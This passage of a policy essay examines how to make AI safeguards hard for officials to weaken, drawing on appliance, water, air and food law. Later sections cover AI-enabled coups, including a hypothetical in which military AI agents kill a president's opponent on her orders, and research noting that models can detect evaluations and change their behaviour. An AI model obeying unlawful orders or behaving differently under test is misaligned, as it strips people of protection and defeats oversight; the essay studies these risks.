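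The Second Circuit ruled against the department in January 2004. The judges found that Congress had consistently treated publication as the decisive step elsewhere in the statute. The department met its deadlines by publishing a rule, and manufacturers' time to comply ran from publication. The clause therefore protected SEER 13 from the day the standard appeared in the Federal Register.

The judges also pointed out that the department controlled both events in its definition, so it could keep the clause from ever applying by postponing a rule indefinitely or reconsidering it repeatedly. The department claimed an "inherent" power to reconsider its rules, but the court answered that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. Anyone who thought a standard too strict had 60 days to ask an appeals court to review it. As a second ground, the court held that the postponements violated the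 Administrative Procedure Act.

New air conditioners had to meet SEER 13 from January 2006. *13 SEER Standard for Central Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps*, from the government's energy statistics agency, describes this as a 30 per cent increase in efficiency. The clause worked because it was short, allowed the secretary no exceptions, and was part of a statute that let states and consumer groups sue.

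### Ways around the clause

The department based its May 2025 proposals on new readings of the same sentence. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE Announces New Wave of Energy Efficiency Rollbacks*, the department argued that rescinding a rule does not count as prescribing an "amended standard". It also argued that the clause protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute, so the department may undo anything it added later.

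On that second reading, the government should have won in 2004, because SEER 12 was still stricter than the SEER 10 in the statute. A 1987 Senate report gives this reading some support by describing the floor as the standards "established by the legislation". But Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) identifies several problems with it. The clause covers every "covered product", including products the department added and for which Congress never set a number. The statute's next paragraph uses "maximum" for the department's own standards. And since *Loper Bright*, the department must persuade a court that its reading is the best one, which looks difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) also describes the 2004 ruling as conflicting with parts of the department's argument, though it notes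 that few courts have interpreted the clause.

The Department of Energy has a better chance of weakening standards for products that Congress did not name. In *Energy Conservation Program* (2025), its proposal to end the 2016 standard for battery chargers, the department asked whether the clause applies to them, since they "do not appear to be" on the statute's main list of covered products. The department can also withdraw its earlier decision to cover a product, as it did in May 2025 for a category of miscellaneous gas products. Officials could use the same tactic on an AI statute that forbade them to weaken the rules for "covered models" but let them decide which models to cover.

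By September 2026, the department had finalized none of its 2025 proposals to rescind 17 standards, according to The Western Journal's *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer*. *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) noted that the department was still considering the cutbacks in November. The clause probably contributed to the delay, since a coalition of states was ready to sue, but the department has not said so.

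The department has meanwhile used methods that the clause does not cover. In May 2026 it announced that it would not seek penalties for commercial water heaters that miss a new standard if they are made before October 2027, a year after the standard was due to start. In July it proposed making future standards harder to issue by requiring each update to cut a product's energy use by 10 per cent over 30 years or save a very large amount of energy nationally. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) tested a 2020 threshold, which was measured differently, against 26 rulemakings completed between 2013 and 2017 and found that 14 would have failed. The clause prevents the department from loosening a standard but doesn't require it to tighten one. An AI statute would have the same gap if it allowed officials to lower a compute threshold without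 requiring them to.

An agency can also ask a court to make a change that the statute forbids the agency to make itself. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, each revision of a standard must "maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons". In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for six PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Water suppliers and chemical companies sued, and after Trump took office the EPA asked the judges to strike down its own limits for four of the six. Community groups called this an "end run" around the clause, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA’s Effort to Pull Back PFAS Limits Spurs Statutory Tug of War*.

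The court refused in January 2026 to cancel the limits without a full hearing. At the September hearing, the EPA conceded that it had taken some procedural steps out of order, and the limits on chemicals other than PFOA and PFOS might not survive, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits*. An anti-backsliding clause can't save a rule that was unlawful from the start. In August 2026, another court struck down a Biden-era standard for stoves because the Energy Department had used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial rules, according to KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens*. An agency that wants its rule to last therefore has good reason to follow the required procedures. A statute can also give supporters of a rule the right to defend it in court when the government will not.

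Changing the unit of measurement can weaken a rule too. The EPA replaced its one-hour standard for ozone with an eight-hour standard in 1997, and the D.C. Circuit (2009) found that part of the agency's plan for the new standard violated the Clean Air Act's anti-backsliding provision. If a regulator replaces a compute threshold with a measure of what models can do, the statute should require the new measure to cover every model the old one covered, or at least every equally dangerous model.

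### Exceptions that need evidence

Section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act is less rigid than the appliance clause. It applies to permits that limit what a factory or sewage plant may discharge into rivers and lakes. EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) divides it into a ban on relaxing certain limits, a list of exceptions, and a floor that applies even when an exception does.

Officials may relax some limits if, for example, the plant has changed substantially, the original permit contained a technical mistake, or new information would have justified a weaker limit. But new information does not include "revised regulations, guidance, or test methods", so an agency can't issue looser guidance and then cite it to justify a looser permit. No exception can allow a discharge that would violate water quality standards.

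The manual gives the example of a factory that may release 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre but already releases 100 and wants its limit raised to match. The river does not meet its quality standard, but new modelling shows that it would if the factory released 75. The limit can therefore be raised to 75 but not to 100.

This design suits AI better than an absolute ban in one respect, because early rules on a new technology are likely to contain mistakes. Officials could drop a required test if they showed it was useless. However, a reluctant agency could use any exception to argue for weakening a rule. The exceptions in section 402(o) are at least more specific than the conditions in the EU AI Act, which preserve only an "overall" level of protection.

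Courts enforce required findings when the statute spells them out. In 2000 the EPA listed coal- and oil-fired power plants as sources of toxic air pollution, which meant strict limits on mercury. To remove them from the list, it had to find that no plant in the category emitted enough to endanger public health or the environment. In 2005 the agency removed them without making that finding, arguing that it could correct its earlier decision. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *New Jersey v. EPA* (2008), for much the same reason that the Second Circuit had rejected the Energy Department's claim to "inherent" power.

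A required finding protects less if it is easy to make or has little to do with safety. In August 2026 Senator Mike Lee proposed a bill that would let the Energy Department weaken an appliance standard on "clear and convincing evidence". That standard of proof is demanding, but one permitted ground is that the change would keep out foreign competitors. A similar exception in an AI law would let officials drop a safety test because Chinese developers did not have to take it.

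### Waivers and waiting periods

The Clean Air Act lets a president exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollution for up to two years if he determines that the technology to comply is not available and that the exemption serves national security. In 2024 the EPA tightened the limits for coal-fired power plants and found that most plants already met the main new limit. Trump still exempted dozens of coal-fired plants from the tighter limits in April 2025.

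The provision puts a time limit and two conditions on an exemption, but a president can renew the exemption any number of times. He also makes the findings himself, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover them. A stricter provision would let only an agency head grant exemptions, limit each exemption to one product, and cap the number of renewals.

By law, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice, with detailed reasons, before removing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal department. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving notice. In September a district judge found the dismissals unlawful, but she did not reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

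The waiting period failed partly because the statute didn't say what would happen if a president ignored it. A drafter can specify that a change has no legal effect until the period ends. The wait is also more useful if someone other than Congress can act during it, such as a state or a rival company seeking an injunction.

### Deadlines that enforce themselves

The department has missed many of the appliance law's deadlines. It had missed 17 by 1997 and 25 by 2005, and in 2021 it reported that 33 rulemakings were late, according to the Congressional Research Service. Courts and settlements eventually forced the department to issue some of the overdue rules. Four rules that officials had signed in 2016 were not published until January 2020.

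Congress had more success with hazardous waste. In 1984 it set a series of fixed deadlines for the EPA to issue treatment standards, and banned companies from disposing of untreated waste on land if the EPA missed them. Companies that would otherwise have opposed the standards now needed them, because the alternative was a complete ban. The EPA issued the last major set in time for the final deadline in May 1990.

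Congress tried the same method with light bulbs, with less success. Under a 2007 law, the Energy Department had until the start of 2017 to finish a rule that would save a specified amount of energy. If it failed, the law would ban sales of ordinary bulbs that gave less than 45 lumens per watt from 2020, ending most sales of incandescent and halogen bulbs. The department did not finish the rule, partly because Congress had for years barred it from spending money on bulb standards. In 2019 the Trump administration claimed that the ban had not been triggered, because the department had never made a preliminary decision mentioned in the law. The Biden administration accepted in 2022 that the ban applied, and full enforcement began in August 2023, more than three years late.

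The hazardous waste ban depended on the date and on whether a standard existed, both of which anyone could check. The light bulb ban left room to argue that the department's own inaction had kept the ban from being triggered. In an AI statute, the safest consequence of agency inaction is a rule that companies must follow without any announcement from the government. It also matters whether inaction strengthens or weakens the rules. Under the proposed SANDBOX Act, an agency that missed its deadline would count as not objecting to a waiver, so delay would weaken the rules.

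### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It can protect a safeguard if it applies to the executive's power to loosen that safeguard, because the power then lapses if Congress does nothing. In March 2020, for example, the FBI lost a power to obtain business records in terrorism cases because Congress could not agree on a renewal.

The same inaction ends a safeguard if the sunset applies to the safeguard itself. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Even a safeguard with broad support may lapse. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend security rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed.

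A president can also create sunsets. In Executive Order 14270, from April 2025, Trump told agencies to add expiry dates to certain existing regulations and to treat them as no longer effective after those dates, as far as the law allowed. A statute can prevent this by stating that a regulation stays in force until the agency replaces it with one at least as protective.

Legislators often include a sunset because they expect a technology to change, which is a fair concern with AI. They could require a review instead. Under the appliance law, the department must reconsider each standard about every six years, but the old standard stays in force if the department does nothing.

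### Drafting a duty to test frontier models

Suppose Congress wanted independent experts to test frontier models before release, and began with this text:

> The secretary of commerce shall issue regulations requiring developers to test frontier models before release. The secretary may set the compute threshold for a frontier model, and may waive any requirement in the public interest.

The secretary issues regulations with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A later secretary opposes them and repeals them after a comment period. A court could order him to issue new ones but could not dictate their content, so he might accept a developer's own statement that its model was safe. The duty should therefore apply directly to developers:

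> A developer may not release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until an independent laboratory has tested whether the model can help users build weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks. This duty applies from 1 January 2028, whether or not the secretary has issued regulations. The secretary may add tests by regulation, adjust the threshold, and waive the duty in the public interest.

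Repealing the regulations would now remove only the extra tests. But the secretary could still announce on his first day that the public interest required a waiver for every developer. Congress could replace the last clause with a narrower power:

> The secretary may waive the duty for one named model, for up to 60 days, after finding in writing that its release is necessary to respond to an emergency that threatens lives and that no tested model would serve. The secretary may renew the waiver once. A waiver takes effect three days after the secretary has published the finding and the evidence and sent them to Congress.

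A secretary who wanted to help one company would now have to describe an actual emergency in public. Courts would probably give him some leeway on whether the emergency was serious enough, but he could no longer excuse the whole industry or keep renewing a waiver until a model was obsolete.

He could still "adjust" the threshold by raising it to 10²⁷. If he decided that fine-tuning did not count as training, some developers could stay under the old number without changing anything they did. Drawing on the air conditioner case, Congress could write:

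> The secretary may lower the threshold by regulation but may not raise it. Once the secretary publishes a lower threshold in the Federal Register, only an act of Congress may raise, postpone, suspend or rescind it. Training includes fine-tuning and the generation of training data by other models, and the secretary may not narrow this definition.

The list of verbs counters the arguments the Energy Department made in 2002 and 2025. Publication is the trigger, and postponements and rescissions both count as changes. Congress might also limit how far the secretary can lower the threshold, because a hostile official could otherwise use the power to burden small developers that pose little risk.

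Under this version, if models trained with 10²⁶ operations became common and proved harmless, developers would have to keep paying for pointless tests until Congress acted. An exception modelled on the Clean Water Act would be more flexible. The secretary could exempt a class of models if independent tests showed that they lacked the dangerous abilities named in the statute. He could not rely on revised guidance as evidence or exempt any model that had failed a test.

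The secretary could still accept a laboratory with low standards as "independent" unless the statute defined the term. He could also leave the section unchanged and decline to enforce it, so the statute would need another enforcer.

### Why some laws last longer than others

Careful wording cannot guarantee that a law keeps its political support. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several major US reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, lasted. Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, new airlines entered the market, and existing ones rebuilt their networks around hubs. Soon few companies had much to gain from the old system, and no agency was left to run it. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes in return for lower rates, but it eroded. The lobbyists who wanted tax breaks and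 the committees that could grant them remained, and few businesses had invested in keeping the tax code simple.

Patashnik concluded that reforms last when they change who holds power and lead companies and agencies to make investments that a reversal would waste. The appliance law fits this fairly well. In 2001, the air conditioner makers' association asked for a weaker standard when the new one was weeks old and its members had years left to comply. In 2025, trade groups for appliance makers objected to the proposed rollbacks because their members had already invested in more efficient products, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances*. The products and groups were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

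An anti-backsliding clause may encourage such investment. Legal Planet argues that manufacturers have more reason to look for cheaper ways to comply when they can't lobby the department for a lower standard. De Laski (2025), who supports efficiency standards, told a House hearing that the clause protects manufacturers' innovations and investments.

A duty to test AI models would probably commit companies less firmly than an efficiency standard for air conditioners does. A factory that has retooled to make efficient air conditioners cannot easily recover the money, but a developer can stop paying for tests as soon as the duty ends. The rule's strongest defenders might be companies that exist because of it, such as testing laboratories and auditors. Developers that had already tested their models might also object if a rival could skip testing.

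Statistical studies link a law's durability to the politics of its passage. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan used survival analysis to estimate when Congress would amend major US laws from the decades after the Second World War. They found that conditions at the time of passage still mattered years later, and that laws passed under divided government were more likely to be amended. One possible reason is that such laws contain compromises neither party much likes. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that a programme was more likely to end or shrink once the balance of parties in Congress had shifted from what it was when the programme was created.

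These studies are about Congress, not the executive, and an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. They are still a reason for some caution about an AI statute passed in 2027 or 2028, when a Democratic Congress would need Trump's signature. The statute would need votes from both parties, but the next government might well want to revise it.

The appliance law had that kind of support for a long time. Congress amended it six times between 1987 and 2012, always with votes from both parties, according to de Laski. That support has since weakened. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel three new standards, and in February 2026 the House passed a bill that would let the energy secretary revoke existing ones. The anti-backsliding clause restrains the secretary, but Congress can still change it.

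## How hard should AI safeguards be to change?

A clause that stops officials from weakening a rule also stops them from correcting it if it turns out to be bad. For air conditioners, a mistake would waste some electricity or make some machines overpriced. Some researchers think the stakes are far higher for AI, because a president or a company could use it to seize power, and they want limits that no president can lift alone. Others expect today's rules on frontier models to be out of date within a few years and want officials to be able to fix them quickly.

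### When a leader no longer needs people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that would-be dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers have to hold the streets and officials have to carry out orders, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. A leader whose AI systems did this work and obeyed only him would no longer need anyone's consent. O'Keefe (2025) makes the same point in *Law-Following AI*, calling an imperfectly loyal workforce "a significant safeguard against tyranny". Resistance from workers outside government also matters, because it makes a coup less profitable.

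This check operated in South Korea on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly. Legislators got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law within about three hours of his announcement. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote partly to their reluctance and partly to protesters. One episode can't show how often reluctance stops a coup, and it is still a forecast that AI could replace such soldiers and police.

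Davidson and colleagues propose a long list of precautions. Several of them would last only as long as the person they restrain allowed it.

| Proposal | Who could drop it |
|---|---|
| Developers forbid their models to help with a coup | The developer |
| Auditors check models for secret loyalties | The developer, unless a law requires the audit |
| The military buys AI from several suppliers | The defence secretary, unless a statute requires it |
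| No one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup | The president, unless a statute forbids it |
| The legislature builds its own technical expertise | The legislature |

The two military rules need a statute most, because a president who planned to abuse these systems could start by rewriting the directive. A developer's own rules don't depend on the executive's permission, but the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company insisted on stricter terms. Congress can hire its own experts, though its budget is also in a bill that the president signs.

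This does not justify strict rules in general. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and a strict rule can produce that outcome. The limited release of GPT-5.6 was brief and may well have been justified. But a president who could keep a model from everyone except his own officials would gain power by tightening a safeguard, and a clause that lets officials tighten a rule but never loosen it would not prevent this.

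### Would an AI system refuse an unlawful order?

O'Keefe wants to build the lost check into the AI systems. A law-following AI would refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which obeys its user and avoids breaking the law only when a violation might get the user into trouble. In one of the article's scenarios, set in 2032, a president struggling to win re-election orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent, an order human soldiers would have a duty to disobey. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

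Punishment after the fact works less well when an AI system causes the harm. A prisoner can sue a warden who withholds needed medicine out of spite, but the federal civil rights law that allows the suit applies only to a "person". If an AI system running the prison did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. O'Keefe therefore wants governments to test AI agents before giving them dangerous powers and reject any that don't reliably follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that agents should obey the law even when told not to. The systems would have legal duties without the rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation.

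The proposal has a gap when the executive itself writes the law. O'Keefe counts regulations among the authoritative sources of law, along with the Constitution, statutes and court decisions. Once an agency loosens a regulation, a system that follows regulations will follow the looser version.

A president might want to use tax audits against his opponents. If the only limit were a passage in the tax agency's manual, officials could delete it and a law-following AI would start the audits. In 1998 Congress made it a crime for a president to ask "any officer or employee" of the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular taxpayer, and he can't change that rule alone. But an AI agent is neither an officer nor an employee. A system that read the statute literally might conclude that the president could ask it directly, while one that read the statute by its purpose would refuse.

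More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a Cambridge workshop in August 2025, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records as an open question whether such AI should interpret the law by its text or its purpose. Whoever makes that choice will have considerable control over what a safeguard means. In Executive Order 14215 of February 2025, Trump declared that his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law bind all executive branch employees. An administration could likewise configure government AI to follow the law as the president interprets it.

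Designers could instead have the system predict how courts would rule, as O'Keefe and colleagues discuss. That would help with tax audits, where the statute is fairly clear, but less with something like Commerce's refusal to enforce the AI diffusion rule, on which no court ever ruled. Law-following AI would therefore make a durable rule harder to disobey, but would do little to protect a rule that the executive can rewrite.

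### Learning what passes review

A new administration may not need to rewrite any rules if it can find out what the existing procedures let through. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models this risk mathematically. Governments that use AI for administrative decisions have to check its output against the law, so they adopt standard criteria that either pass an action or flag it. Their successors inherit this system. Officials can then reword and resubmit an action until a version passes that still does what they wanted.

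Peterson imagines an executive who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. With human staff, he would have to persuade many officers to interpret the rules selectively, and some would refuse or talk to the press. An AI review process can handle many cases and gives consistent feedback on each attempt to skew it.

In the model, standardising the review makes blatant violations easier to catch, which lowers F₀, the chance that open abuse succeeds. It also makes the pass mark easier to learn. If *x* is the share of decisions that go through the AI process and *s* is how standardised the review is, the chance that an autocratic successor succeeds by either route is:

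F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^−(μ₀ + ηxs)

Here μ₀ is the risk of procedurally clean abuse without a standardised process, and η is higher when officials can more easily make repeated attempts.

Some invented numbers, with *x* at 0.5, η at 1 and μ₀ at zero, show how raising *s* can either lower or raise the total risk. If raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts F₀ from 50 to 30 per cent, the total risk falls from 55 to 43 per cent. But if raising *s* from 0.8 to 1 cuts F₀ only from 10 to 8 per cent, the total risk rises from 40 to 44 per cent.

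Peterson presents a model but no data, and doesn't test the paper's predictions. One prediction is that, after a change of government, contested actions that meet procedural requirements will be more common where agencies rely more on standardised AI review. The turning point follows largely from assuming that each round of standardisation adds less deterrence against open abuse than the last, but keeps making it easier to learn how to get approval. Peterson accepts that the effect could shrink or disappear if clearer rules also removed enough legal grey areas.

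The model is still useful to drafters because it distinguishes records, which show outsiders what officials did, from standard criteria, which insiders can use to predict what will pass review. Peterson would keep full records but limit how often officials can resubmit, separate the reviewers from the people who carry out the action, and speed up remedies. If the model is right, a legislature that fixed a detailed compliance checklist in statute could help the officials it meant to restrain.

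### Rules that stop fitting

Compute thresholds are the clearest case for flexibility. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. A tenfold drop takes about 3.3 halvings, so at the central rate developers could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with one that took 10²⁵ in a little over two years. At the ends of the range, it would take about 17 months or nearly four years.

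The Chinese company DeepSeek had already shown that a capable model can fall well below a compute threshold. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. The underlying model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's threshold is about three times as high, and California's is about 30 times as high.

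These figures support a power to lower thresholds, which people who want durable safeguards can usually accept. The main dispute is over raising thresholds as large training runs become common. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be dangerous in 2028, even if stronger models exist by then, unless defences have improved.

Leaving the number to an agency doesn't guarantee quick updates either. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., LawAI, 2024) lists legal obstacles to updating such definitions quickly, including the end of *Chevron* deference and the major questions doctrine.

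Changes in enforcement can make a rule drift from its purpose even if its wording stays the same. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law, which regulators enforce selectively. Automated monitoring of the whole internet could give rarely enforced provisions effects that legislators never intended. People often resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support. A law-following AI would apply the rules to itself almost as thoroughly, so a mistake in the rules would matter more once such systems were common.

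Legislators are likely to make mistakes because they have to act before they know much. Gaikwad and colleagues cite what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

American food law shows how a durable rule can become outdated. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, and the ban began to cover pesticide residues that posed a negligible risk. The Environmental Protection Agency decided in 1988 to make an exception for negligible risks, but a federal appeals court held in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) that the agency had no power to do so. Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause in 1996. The clause still covers other additives, and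 in January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used it to ban the dye Red No. 3, even though the dye causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that does not occur in humans.

The Delaney Clause limited the executive very effectively, and for the same reason it led to bans that probably did little for anyone's health. Congress took four years after the court's ruling to fix the problem with pesticides, and several generations of AI models could be released in that time.

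An emergency may require the government to tighten or loosen AI rules quickly. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 under an existing export-control law, so a hard-to-change testing duty would not have slowed it down. Emergencies that require looser rules are more difficult. Suppose attackers were exploiting a flaw in hospital software and only an untested model could write the repair in time. A ban on releasing untested models could then lead to deaths, although the developer might avoid the problem by running the model itself and handing over only the repair. If that was not enough, a short waiver for that one model would be sufficient.

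### Changes agreed in advance

A company that makes a medical device with machine learning can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA. The plan sets out the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes these plans as a mechanism for devices that evolve after deployment. Congress authorised them in 2022.

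Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes on brain scans and expects to retrain it on images from newer scanners. The company can release the retrained version without a new application if that version is as accurate as the plan requires. The company would have to apply again if it wanted the software to look for tumours as well.

For AI safeguards, the legislature would take the FDA's role and the regulator would take the company's. A statute could lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations as soon as independent testers found that a model between those two levels could give serious help with a biological weapon. It could also exempt a class of models from testing after every model in the class had passed for, say, two years. Officials would apply the formula but could not choose the result, and the legislature would not have to vote on each change.

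Much would then depend on the tests. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. A good result may therefore mean little, but a bad result is more reliable because a model that gives dangerous help in a test is evidently able to do so. A statute could allow a rule to be tightened after a single failed test but require more than passed tests to loosen it.

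The FDA's experience is also with simpler products. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology, and none used generative AI. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong, but notes that most of these devices are narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess. Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgement.

Another compromise is to fix a law's aim in the statute and let officials set the technical details, much as the EU treaties stop the Commission from changing a law's essential elements. But a technical detail can decide whether the law achieves its aim, as the Energy Department showed when it redefined "showerhead."

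Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty that an agency has from a right that an affected person can invoke, which could help legislators decide what to make hard to change. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use, for example, directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but specifies that it creates no enforceable right. A legislature could put into statute the right to know about an AI-assisted decision, challenge it and have it corrected, and let officials revise the forms and deadlines whenever they like. This approach suits decisions about benefits or jobs better than it suits frontier models, whose most serious risks fall on the public at large.

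### Where the two sides part

People who favour durable rules and people who favour flexible ones disagree partly about whether useful rules are more likely to be dropped or harmful rules to prove too hard to change. Since 2025 US officials have dropped several AI rules, while it is hard to name an AI rule that did harm because nobody could change it. But the record is short, and most of the dropped rules were easy to drop because the executive had made them. Neglect of existing rules may be more common than either problem. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review in which implementation could be verified from public records for fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements.

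They also disagree about which mistake is easier to undo. A legislature that has locked in a needless test can repeal it, though it will have wasted some years. But people whose government no longer needs their cooperation may not get another chance to vote. Even if the danger of such a government is fairly unlikely, this is a good reason to make some rules hard to change, but only those that bear directly on the danger, such as who may command military AI, and not details like the wording of a reporting form. Nobody can estimate the danger from past cases, because no leader has yet attempted a coup with AI systems in place of soldiers.

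The last disagreement is about whether officials who can adjust a technical detail will use that power to change the policy. Officials have done so with appliances, but no government appears to have used a delegated power to raise or lower a compute threshold for frontier models. California may provide an early test of the slower alternative, in which legislators decide after hearing from experts, once its legislature has the first recommendations on SB 53's definitions.
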